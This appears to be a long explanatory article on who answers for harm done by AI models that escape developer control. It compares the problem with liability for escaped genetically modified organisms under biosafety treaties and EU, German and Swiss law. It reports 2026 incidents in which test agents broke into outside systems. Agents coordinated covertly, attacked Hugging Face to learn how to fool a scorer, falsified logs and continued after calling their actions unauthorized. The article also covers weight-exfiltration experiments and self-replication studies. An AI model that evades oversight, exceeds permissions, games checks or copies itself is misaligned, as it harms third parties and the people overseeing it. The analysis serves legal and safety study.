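# Who answers for harm done by AI models that escape or spread beyond control

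## What does it mean for an AI model to escape, and has it happened?

Liability for escaped AI models concerns who must deal with the harm, and who must pay for it, when a model acts or spreads outside the place where its developer meant it to run. Before 2026 the subject was mostly theoretical. In the summer of that year, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. In August, *AI Safety Newsletter #78* (2026), a short notice from the University of Copenhagen's AI law group, raised the question of how to attribute liability for harm that runaway agents cause.

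Biosafety law already addresses who answers for harm when organisms, such as genetically modified ones, escape and multiply. How well its rules fit AI depends on exactly what escaped, because people have used "escape" for events that have little in common physically.

### Weights, agents and copies

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, which developers call weights. During training, a company runs enormous amounts of text and practice tasks through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. After that, anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, with or without the developer's knowledge. The file can fit easily on a cheap external drive. For example, the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, take up about 119 gigabytes, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and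 Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly keep the models' weights on servers they control and sell access. Customers send requests to those servers, which run the model and send back answers, so customers can use the model without having a copy of it.

An agent is a model connected to tools and software that let it carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. The software, often called a harness, passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results to the model. The model's weights can therefore be stored in one building while its commands run on a machine in another country. Much of the confusion about escape comes from not distinguishing between the weights moving and the commands running somewhere new.

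"Copy" has a similar double meaning. A developer can run one set of weights thousands of times at once, with each run acting as a separate agent with its own task. If the developer stops its servers, they all stop. But a copy of the weights on someone else's machine will still work after the developer has deleted the original.

### Four terms of liability

Civil liability is a duty to compensate a victim, enforced by a court. If an agent breaks into a company's servers, for example, the company might sue for the cost of cleaning them up. Administrative liability is a duty to deal with damage and pay for it, enforced by a public authority without a victim having to sue. For example, an environmental agency can order a factory to clean up a river.

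Fault liability requires proof of carelessness or intent. Strict liability applies however careful the defendant was, although a claimant normally still has to prove the damage and its cause. Civil claims and administrative duties can each be based on fault or strict.

### Four kinds of escape

Sourbut (2026) complains in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that headline phrases like "rogue AI" leave people talking past each other. Sourbut distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. For questions of liability, it helps to sort cases a little differently, by where the model's weights end up and who moved them.

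In a *breakout*, an agent acts on outside systems without permission while its weights stay with the developer. Because the model still runs on the developer's servers, the developer can end a breakout by shutting them down, as long as it knows the breakout is happening.

In *self-exfiltration*, a model copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control. Shutting down the developer's servers does not stop the copy, and no human chose to make it.

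In a *theft or leak*, a person copies the model, whether an outside hacker, a spy on the staff or a careless employee. The physical result is the same as in self-exfiltration, but a court will also examine the role of that person, whose actions came between the developer's and whatever the model did next.

In *self-propagation*, an agent sets up working copies of itself on other machines, and those copies can do the same. As the copies spread to more machines, more owners unknowingly run the model on hardware they pay for.

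An agent that breaks out might then obtain its own weights, and a thief might set a stolen model to copy itself. But a breakout alone leaves the developer with everything it had before, which will matter in deciding who was legally in control.

Deliberate publication belongs to none of the four. Many developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone may download, and they can lose control of these models just as completely as in an escape. Developers have very little say over how people use open models, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out, whereas they can restrict a closed model and repair its safeguards after release. The same newsletter reports an open letter in which more than 50 companies called open-weight models essential to American leadership in AI. Unlike with an escape, somebody chose to release the model on a known date and can be asked to defend that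 decision. A published model can still be involved in an escape later if someone builds a self-propagating agent from it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest breakout on record took place in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and never meant to release.

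The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent has to attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI states in its technical report that 198 of them had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed among themselves came from that group.

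The agents were not supposed to communicate with one another. They began doing so in May, when an agent on a training run could not get a file it needed. It left a note in an internal service from which agents fetched software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and answered them. By late June agents had gained administrator rights over the package service, and on 4 July they overloaded it until it went down. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the messages, and resumed testing. On 8 July an agent with an apparently impossible task found a new way to leave messages there.

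What followed is known in some detail because OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research read the records on its premises. About 1,200 agents took part in the unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, so most took no part. The research model accounted for most of the activity, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the inquiry with the same title, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5 per cent.

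The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. On 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users exposed in public and posted them for the other agents. On 11 July agents began to run their own commands inside Hugging Face. By OpenAI's count, they executed code on 41 production servers (live machines that serve real users) and took full control of at least one. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level access in several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in less than 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories, read some private data and collected credentials for cloud accounts and for the staff messaging system. They also used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a launching point, and stored material in a user's account on another service that OpenAI does not name.

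The intrusion was broad but did fairly limited damage. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, Fortune (2026) reported. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. One agent altered a private code repository and opened a draft change to it, but the draft never reached Hugging Face's live systems. The exposed data, stolen credentials and cost of the clean-up were real harms, but far less serious than the destruction of a hospital network.

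After reading the agents' written reasoning, METR's investigators concluded that most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the automatic scorer worked and how to fool it. Early accounts had held that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. But within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the agents' actions did not improve their scores. Some agents had noted that the attack was probably outside their instructions. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," before continuing.

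Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the company chose the test, removed the safeguards and supplied the computing power, and its staff had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. These facts will matter in any argument about fault.

METR's findings have limits. Its agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour during a short period ending on 13 July, not the quality of the safeguards. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and some of the agents under investigation had falsified parts of their own logs. The main figures are probably the right order of magnitude, because the message board survived and its messages could be counted.

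According to published accounts, the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout the attack. The agents left a small control program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched orders and sent back results, but it was ordinary software with no model inside it. Once OpenAI had shut down the research model and locked away its weights, there was no copy at Hugging Face that could continue the attack.

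A breakout can nevertheless outlast the agents that started it. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI research model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator access there, even though no model weights had moved.

### The Claude incidents and other breakouts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. It found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation, and described them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and reported that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as serious.

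Each time, Claude was asked to find a flag in a fictional company's network and told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration in an outside contractor's test environment had left it connected to the internet. Unlike in the OpenAI case, no barrier failed, because there was none between Claude and the internet.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Its reasoning shows that it recognized the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install their tools. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security firm that Claude had never targeted, and Claude used the credentials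 it collected there to get further into the firm's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, since Claude had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. By September it judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning at odds with what the developer wants, and admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was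 unambiguous.

The two diagnoses point to different mistakes. Courts know how to handle an error like a badly configured test environment, which involves the contractor, Irregular, as well as Anthropic. A reckless model raises the harder question of what the developer could have known before the test. Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this was a statement about repairs, not an admission of liability.

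In all four incidents, an agent worked alone and did not conceal its actions. Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in the three incidents the company disclosed in July.

Meta has said that its models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains, so the model went beyond its permission without getting past any barrier.

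In a later newsletter, the Center for AI Safety describes a man who asked his agent, which ran on software called OpenClaw, to book him into a gym class. The agent hacked the gym's administrative system and interfered with the waiting list. The harm was trivial, but this was not a laboratory test, and the person who started the agent was a customer.

### Weights that leave the developer

By autumn 2026, there was no publicly known, confirmed case of a model taking its own weights out of a developer's systems. Sourbut wrote on 9 October, using the Hugging Face attack as the main example, that models had already broken into and out of systems but that full escape was still hypothetical, though perhaps near.

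It is debatable how reassuring this is. OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterwards, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic did not find its January incident until August. Developers that overlook a breakout for that long might also overlook the copying of a model's weights, although a transfer of a hundred gigabytes or more is harder to miss than a few web requests. During the July events, agents also gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and reached the service that stored the company's cloud secrets. That falls short of taking weights, but OpenAI's remedies include tighter control of access to them.

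Models have tried to escape in staged experiments. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents suggesting that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the chance, the model tried to take its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. Platformer, in its coverage of the July attack, noted that Claude Opus 4 tried to steal and back up its weights when testers led it to believe that a hostile actor was about to retrain it. In both cases, the experimenters had set up a situation that encouraged the behaviour. Air and colleagues also report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to 2025, even as models' measured ability to self-replicate rose steeply.

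A model can also escape its developer's control when people steal or leak it. The best-known leak was in 2023, when the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company was then giving only to approved researchers, appeared on the open internet. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a more recent, borderline case, in which unauthorised people gained access to a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The article describes people using the model, not possessing a copy of it. This difference matters because Anthropic can cut off an intruder's access but could not stop someone who had taken the weights from running the model elsewhere.

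### Agents that copy themselves

Researchers had been measuring AI models' ability to self-replicate for some time before 2026. The most systematic early attempt was *RepliBench*, a set of tests the AI Security Institute published in 2025. It divides replication into the abilities an agent would need in the wild: obtaining its own weights, getting itself running on new machines, acquiring the necessary money or computing power, and keeping its access to those machines without being caught. *RepliBench* tested seven frontier models on 20 families of tasks, from opening a cloud account to coordinating a network of machines.

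Given ten attempts at a task, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 when tested on their hardest versions. All the models failed the identity checks that banks use, and they struggled to get weights past realistic defences or to set up copies that would last. A model that fails a necessary step probably can't replicate, but passing every step separately would not prove that it could complete them in sequence.

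In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested hacking and model copying together in a study by Air and colleagues. An agent on one machine received a single written instruction to break into a named target, extract the login details, and install a complete working copy of the model and its harness there. No human stepped in after the start. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

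The researchers had built the targets to be easy to break into. Each had one planted weakness of a common type and no defences, and each stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely do. The Qwen models, whose weights are public, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen instead, because they could not access their own weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep private.

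| Model doing the copying | Weights copied | Working copies / runs without refusal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 9 / 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 0 / 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 4 / 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 / 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 / 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 / 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 / 36 | 81% |
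| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 / 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0 / 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 / 36 | 33% |

These rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate falls to about 15 per cent and the largest Qwen model's to 7, while Claude Opus 4.6, which seldom refused, falls only to about 72. Leaving refusals out makes sense for a study of ability, particularly as the researchers could get round many of them by rewording the request. The trend is clear either way. With refusals left out, the rate rose from 6 per cent for Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent for Opus 4.6, released nine months later in February 2026.

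The researchers also tested whether a copy could make a further copy. In the laboratory, the largest Qwen model managed this in 9 per cent of runs at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. Multiplying the rates for all three steps suggests that roughly one start in a thousand would complete them without a second try, although a real agent could try again. For a demonstration outside the laboratory, the researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave one instruction to the small Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine and started a copy there, which broke into the Finnish one, and so on to India. The researchers stopped the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes, with the last copy in working order. They had arranged for each copy to find its next target under the same name.

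Outside experts doubted the more dramatic readings of the result. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called it "more a worm with a planner attached", a worm being ordinary malicious software that spreads from machine to machine. The critics said that the researchers had told the models to replicate, that the targets were deliberately weak, and that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would attract attention. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thought that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at present, and worried more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks.

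Air and colleagues concede much of this. They set out to measure whether a model could replicate, not whether it would try to. They say the main bottleneck is probably finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable graphics processors, which they did not test. They disagree about size, because the two smaller Qwen models that succeeded each run on a single such processor, which rents for one or two dollars an hour, and large file transfers are routine at companies that work with AI.

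One objection weakened two months after the study appeared, when OpenAI's agents broke into live systems at Hugging Face that nobody had deliberately made vulnerable. But those agents ran on OpenAI's computers and copied no model, so breaking into live systems and copying a model have been demonstrated separately. The objection about size still holds for the largest models. The objection about instructions also matters for liability, because a criminal who tells an agent to spread can at least be pursued, if anyone can find him.

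The runs with Claude Opus 4.6 in the table raise a further legal complication, because the agent that broke in was Anthropic's model and the one it left running was Alibaba's. If that copy had gone on to do harm, Anthropic could have cut off the first agent without stopping the copy, and Alibaba, which had published the weights for anyone to download, would have had no part in the break-in.

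## How does biosafety law treat an organism that escapes?

The main international rules for organisms that can leave a laboratory, cross a border and multiply are in the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress, a 2010 treaty on damage from living modified organisms. The term covers most genetically modified plants, animals and microbes. It also covers modified viruses, because the treaty defines "living" as able to transfer or replicate genetic material. A natural virus that leaks from a laboratory falls outside the treaty because nobody has modified it.

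The treaty binds states, not companies. Each member state must have a law under which a public authority can order the "operator", broadly whoever controls the organism, to contain and repair damage. Whether someone who has lost money can claim compensation depends almost entirely on national law, which varies widely.

### How governments settled on administrative liability

The Supplementary Protocol adds to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety of 2000, which regulates the movement of modified organisms between countries. Both are agreements under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the United Nations' main treaty on protecting nature. Liability was one of the most controversial subjects in the Cartagena talks, according to the Convention's *About the Nagoya - Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol*. Some governments wanted liability rules in the text and others wanted none. By the final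 phase the negotiators had no consensus and no time to reach one, so they postponed the subject. Article 27 of the Cartagena Protocol committed the parties to start work on liability at their first meeting and to try to finish within four years.

The talks began in Kuala Lumpur in February 2004, with a deadline of 2008. A working group of legal and technical experts met five times. *Nagoya-KL Supplementary Protocol* (Nijar and Gan, 2012), a record of the talks by two Malaysian delegates, shows that progress was slow. At the group's last meeting, in March 2008, the draft still ran to 53 pages, and a smaller set of negotiators cut it to 27.

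Governments missed the deadline at Bonn in May 2008, but they compromised there by agreeing to work towards a binding treaty based on administrative liability, with a single article on civil liability and a set of non-binding guidelines alongside. Turning this into a treaty took four more rounds of talks. By the last round, the main disputes were whether the treaty should cover products made from modified organisms and whether operators should have to hold insurance or other financial security. The negotiators finished at 2 a.m. on 11 October 2010, eight hours before the meeting that was to adopt the text opened, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *What has been done on Liability and Redress*. The final version does not mention products, and it leaves financial security to each state.

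Administrative liability had a practical advantage because a public authority can order a clean-up whether or not anyone owns what was harmed. Damage to wild nature often has no victim who could sue, since nobody owns, for example, a population of wild salmon. According to a background paper prepared for the Convention on Biological Diversity's 2014 conference, several civil liability treaties cover environmental damage, but damage to biodiversity was "not well explored".

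It probably also helped that governments did not have to agree on a common standard for private claims. That would have meant choosing between fault and strict liability, and then changing their own courts' rules to match. Article 12 requires each party to have adequate civil liability rules for personal or material damage that accompanies damage to biodiversity, but a party may keep its existing general law. A state that writes a special law should address, "as appropriate", the kind of damage, the standard of liability, who may sue and whether to use channelling, which means directing all liability to one named person such as the permit holder. The state decides what the law says on each of these points.

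Governments kept similar freedom over administrative liability. Article 6 lets them excuse operators for damage caused by an act of God or war, or for any other reason they "deem fit". A state could therefore comply with the treaty whether it made every operator pay for repairs or excused those who had taken care. Article 19 forbids reservations, which states usually use to opt out of part of a treaty, but few states would need one given this much discretion.

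### Which escapes the treaty covers

Article 3 of the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (2011) limits the treaty to organisms that "find their origin in a transboundary movement", meaning a movement across a national border.

Suppose a company sends modified salmon to a research station abroad, which keeps them in tanks, and some get into a river and breed. The treaty applies because it expressly includes organisms "destined for contained use", as well as those meant for food, feed, processing or release into the environment. If the station had created the salmon itself and they stayed in that country's rivers, the treaty would not apply, although national law might. If those salmon then swam into a neighbouring country, the treaty would cover the damage there, because it includes unintentional movements across borders as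 well as illegal ones, such as smuggling.

The treaty covers damage from "any authorized use" of organisms that cross a border lawfully and on purpose. That seems to include an accident during permitted research in tanks. It is less clear whether it includes damage caused when a station lawfully imports salmon for its tanks and then puts them in an open pond without permission. Because the import was legal but the use was not, national law would probably have to settle the matter.

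The treaty also covers only damage within a member state's jurisdiction, which excludes the high seas, and only if the organism's journey began after the treaty took effect for the state it entered. But a member state must apply its implementing law even to organisms that come from non-member countries.

AI models can leave by the same routes. A customer uses a model with permission, a thief moves it illegally, and a model that copied itself to a foreign server would cross the border without its developer intending it. The treaty applies the same basic duties to modified organisms whichever route they take. If an authority finds modified salmon in a river and can identify an operator and the salmon's foreign origin, it can order the operator to deal with them before anyone has established how they got out.

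### What counts as damage

The treaty defines damage as an adverse effect on the conservation and sustainable use of biodiversity, "taking also into account risks to human health". The effect must meet two conditions.

The harm must be measurable or otherwise observable, and the authority should take into account a scientific baseline where one exists. For the salmon, that means knowing roughly how many wild fish the river held before the escape and how much the number varies from year to year, though many rivers have no such records. It also means separating the effect of the escape from that of fishing or pollution.

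The effect must also be significant. The treaty lists factors for judging this, without thresholds:

- whether the change is long-term or permanent, meaning that nature will not repair it within a reasonable time
- how large the change is
- whether the ecosystem can still supply the goods and services it did before
- how far it affects human health

Two competent authorities could look at the same river and reach different answers.

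This definition excludes many of the losses that people would notice first. Suppose pollen from a field of modified maize reaches an organic farm, and the farmer can no longer sell the crop as organic. The farmer has lost money, but there is no damage under the treaty if no wild species has suffered. Article 12 does not cover the loss either, because it requires adequate civil rules only for losses "associated with" damage to biodiversity. The same reasoning probably excludes illness caused by a modified food that has not harmed the environment.

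The harm from AI escapes so far looks much more like the farmer's loss than the damage to the river. In the attack on Hugging Face, known businesses and users bore the losses, and they could in principle sue. For such cases, the useful part of biosafety law is what the treaty left to national legislatures.

### Three laws compared

The European Union, Germany and Switzerland have all joined the Supplementary Protocol, but each had its own liability rules before the treaty existed.

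The EU's Environmental Liability Directive (2004/35/EC) is the closest to the treaty. It creates administrative liability for damage to protected species and habitats, water and land. Operators are liable even without fault for activities listed in an annex. The list includes releasing, transporting and selling genetically modified organisms, and the contained use of modified micro-organisms but not of modified animals. A station whose modified salmon escaped from their tanks would therefore be liable under the directive only if it had been at fault, and only for harm to protected species and habitats. The station would be liable even without fault if modified bacteria leaked from the same building.

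The directive also allows member states to excuse an operator from paying for repairs on two grounds. The permit defence applies if the authorities expressly authorised the event that caused the damage and the operator kept to the conditions. The state-of-knowledge defence applies if, by the science of the time, nobody considered the activity likely to cause damage. In both cases the operator must also show that it was not at fault. The argument for these defences is that a company should be able to rely on what a regulator approved and on what scientists knew. But when a defence succeeds, the public has to pay for the repairs instead.

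Private losses are outside the directive altogether. Article 3 states that it gives private parties no right to compensation.

The German Genetic Engineering Act deals mainly with harm to health and property. Section 32 makes an operator strictly liable to anyone who suffers such harm because of an organism's engineered properties. Section 34 eases part of the burden of proof. The claimant must still show that a modified organism caused the damage, but the court then presumes that the engineered properties were responsible, rather than properties the organism would have had anyway. The operator can rebut this presumption by showing that another explanation is likely. Section 35 gives an injured person with reasonable grounds for suspicion a right to information about the work from the operator and the authorities.

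These strict rules apply to laboratories and field trials. Once a product is approved for sale, section 37 moves claims to ordinary product liability law but removes the manufacturer's usual defence that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

Under Article 30 of the Swiss Gene Technology Act, anyone who needs a permit or has to notify the authorities is strictly liable for damage from contained use and trial releases. If approved farming products, such as seed, harm farms or the people who eat their produce, the permit holder alone is liable to the victims, but can then seek reimbursement from anyone who handled the organisms improperly. For other approved products, the victim must show a defect, but the permit holder is liable even if nobody could have detected it. Under Article 31, the liable party must also pay to restore the environment, and a public body can claim this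 cost if the damaged area has no owner. Under Article 33, the claimant must prove causation, but a court may accept a strong probability if certainty is impossible.

| | EU directive | German Act | Swiss Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of liability | Administrative | Civil | Civil, including environmental repair |
| Who is liable | Operator of the activity | Operator of the laboratory or trial | Person who needs the permit or must notify |
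| Does fault matter? | Not for listed activities, but states may excuse careful operators on two grounds | No | No, but some approved products must be defective |
| What needs proof | Measurable, significant damage and its cause | That the organism caused the damage; the role of its engineered properties is presumed | Damage and cause, with a lower standard where proof is difficult |
| Cap on liability | No general cap | €85 million | None |

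The three laws would treat the organic farmer very differently. The EU directive provides no claim. In Germany, section 36a lets the farmer claim from the neighbour who grew the modified maize, even if that neighbour followed good farming practice. If any of several neighbours could have been the source and nobody can tell which, each is responsible for the whole loss unless a court can divide it. Under Swiss law, the farmer would claim from the company that holds the permit for the seed. The loss could therefore fall on the victim, the nearest user of the technology or the company that brought it to market, and legislators will face the same choice for AI.

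The laws also differ on sabotage and theft. Under the EU directive, an operator need not bear the costs if it proves that a third party caused the damage despite appropriate safety measures. Swiss law releases the defendant from liability if a third party's gross fault caused the damage. The German Act has no comparable exception. If these rules applied to AI, a developer whose model weights were stolen would still be liable under the German rule for harm the model then caused. Under the EU rule, the outcome would depend on whether the developer's security had been appropriate.

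The German and Swiss rules have rarely been tested in practice. Switzerland has had a moratorium on growing modified crops since 2005, and Germany has grown almost none commercially for more than a decade.

### The treaty's record

The Supplementary Protocol needed 40 ratifications to take effect. It had 25 by the convention's 2014 conference and came into force on 5 March 2018, more than seven years after its adoption. The Cartagena Protocol had 173 parties in February 2026, according to the *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental negotiations. Well under half of them have joined the Supplementary Protocol. The Supplementary Protocol's members formally noted "with regret" at their 2022 meeting how few had ratified it.

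Only parties to the Cartagena Protocol can join its supplementary protocol on liability. This currently excludes the United States, Canada and Argentina, which are among the largest growers of modified crops. Nijar and Gan record that American and Canadian officials attended the liability talks as observers. A member state can still apply its law to American seed that causes damage on its territory, but enforcing an order against a company in the United States would be harder.

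The treaty depends entirely on a competent authority that can identify the operator and order it to act, but even members have been slow to designate one. The parties asked each member to do so in 2018 and were still reminding them in October 2024, at a meeting in Cali. There they also invited the remaining Cartagena parties to join and asked for information on financial security.

No authority is publicly known to have used the Supplementary Protocol to order an operator to repair damage, so the treaty has not been shown to work in an emergency. Perhaps no escape has done damage that passes both tests, or the tests are so demanding that authorities do not try. National authorities may also have dealt with incidents under their ordinary environmental laws without mentioning the treaty.

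Article 13 of the liability treaty provides for a review of its effectiveness five years after entry into force, which would have been 2023, if information from members showed a need for one. In 2022, members decided to make this review part of the next general review of the Cartagena Protocol. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* sets out three indicators for the liability treaty: the share of Cartagena parties that have joined, the share of members with the necessary measures in place, and the share that report on them. These would show whether countries have passed laws, but not whether an authority could find an operator quickly or whether anyone had repaired any damage.

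As part of the general review, delegates in Nairobi agreed on recommendations for implementing the Cartagena Protocol in August 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July – 12 August 2026* (2026) lists them. The recommendations went to the October conference in Yerevan, where governments adopted nearly 50 decisions across the convention and its protocols, including one on assessing the risks of living modified organisms, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

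### Which features could carry over to AI

Much of this law does not depend on biology. Administrative liability would be useful when an AI agent has broken into many machines whose owners have not noticed. Most people whose computers ran a malicious package like the one Claude Mythos 5 published would have neither the evidence nor the money to sue a frontier developer. The treaty also covers organisms meant for containment, and a similar rule would suit AI models, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's largest incidents began in tests.

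The German right to information may be the rule that would carry over best to AI. Outside investigators could read OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI agreed. With a right like the one in section 35, an injured company could learn which agents were running and what they did without the developer's consent. The law would still have to protect trade secrets and the details of security flaws.

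An AI law would need a different definition of damage. Logs and backups can record a computer system's exact state before an intrusion, which in some respects makes a better baseline than is available for a river. A company can often restore a damaged database perfectly, which nobody can do with a wild population. But it can't make stolen medical records secret again, and the treaty's tests of natural recovery and ecosystem services don't help in deciding how serious such a loss is. An AI law would need its own threshold, perhaps based on the number of systems affected, the sensitivity of the data or the cost of repair.

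The border-crossing requirement would also make little sense for AI models, because an attack within one country could do just as much harm. The treaty includes it because it grew out of rules about international trade in organisms. In Palisade Research's demonstration, the model crossed borders only because the researchers had rented machines abroad. An escaped agent might choose a target in another country just because the machine was easy to break into.

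German and Swiss law are also hard to apply to AI models because they tie liability to what genetic engineering added to an organism. Courts can compare modified maize with ordinary maize, but a frontier model has no natural version. The closest parallel is an open-weight model that someone else has retrained, where a court might ask whether the harm came from the original model or from the later changes. But a company built the original too, so if the changes did not cause the harm, it would trace back to another possible defendant rather than to nature.

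The biggest obstacle to applying this approach to AI is that it relies on permits. Biosafety law can identify a responsible person fairly easily because releasing a modified organism requires a permit or a notification, as does much laboratory work with such organisms. The Swiss rule and the EU's permit defence both depend directly on this requirement. In most countries, developers need no comparable permit to train or test a frontier model. To channel liability as Swiss law does, a legislature would first have to create a permit or a register, or identify the responsible person by some other test.

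## Who is the operator once the model is out?

Where no permit identifies the person responsible, a law on escaped models could define the operator by control, as the Supplementary Protocol does. Article 2 of the text published by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity defines the operator as "any person in direct or indirect control of the living modified organism". Under national law, operators may include the permit holder, the person who placed the organism on the market, the developer, producer, notifier, exporter, importer, carrier and supplier, and a state can add others.

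This works well while the organism is in somebody's tank, greenhouse or lorry. Once it is loose, nobody controls it, so on a literal reading it has no operator. Article 5 adds to the confusion because it requires the authority to identify the operator "which has caused the damage", which refers to past conduct, while Article 2 defines the operator in the present tense, without specifying a time.

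### What the negotiators argued about

According to Nijar and Gan, delegates began with three options for defining the operator, two of which specified when the person had to have control. One covered anyone with direct or indirect control over the activity at the time of the incident, or over the organism when the condition that led to the damage arose. Another listed people, from the developer to the supplier. The third covered only a person in "operational control" of the activity at the time of the incident.

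Ten delegations, among them Brazil, India, Japan and the European Union, supported the short version at some point. India thought that "control" without a qualifier was too broad. Japan's reason was that the operator had to be someone capable of taking response measures, the steps that contain or repair damage. The African Group preferred the list and pointed out that an operator could exert control indirectly. Bolivia objected that "operational" control would leave out gene flow, in which engineered genes spread into other populations through breeding. Mexico replied that gene flow does no damage by itself.

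Much of the argument was about whom the definition of "operator" should cover. India asked to exclude farmers explicitly, and New Zealand answered that large-scale farmers might sometimes have to be liable. Malaysia argued that if the damage came from an intrinsic quality of a seed, the seed's producer should bear the burden. Switzerland wanted the words "direct or indirect" so that the definition would cover a permit holder who had sold the product and no longer controlled it. Paraguay tried to add a test of intention, recklessness or negligence, but the EU objected that this would make identifying the operator subjective.

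Delegates agreed on the definition in Kuala Lumpur in June 2010, after they had settled all the others in Article 2. They dropped "operational", kept "direct or indirect", turned the list into examples and removed every reference to time. At the same meeting they decided that the treaty should deal with damage from the organism itself, not from activities involving it, and took the word "activity" out of several articles.

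Switzerland's argument suggests that someone can still have "indirect control" of an organism after letting go of it. A court may consult the negotiating record when a treaty's wording is unclear, but one delegation's explanation is weak evidence of what all the delegations agreed. In practice, the words "as determined by domestic law" leave the decision to each state.

### Three readings of control

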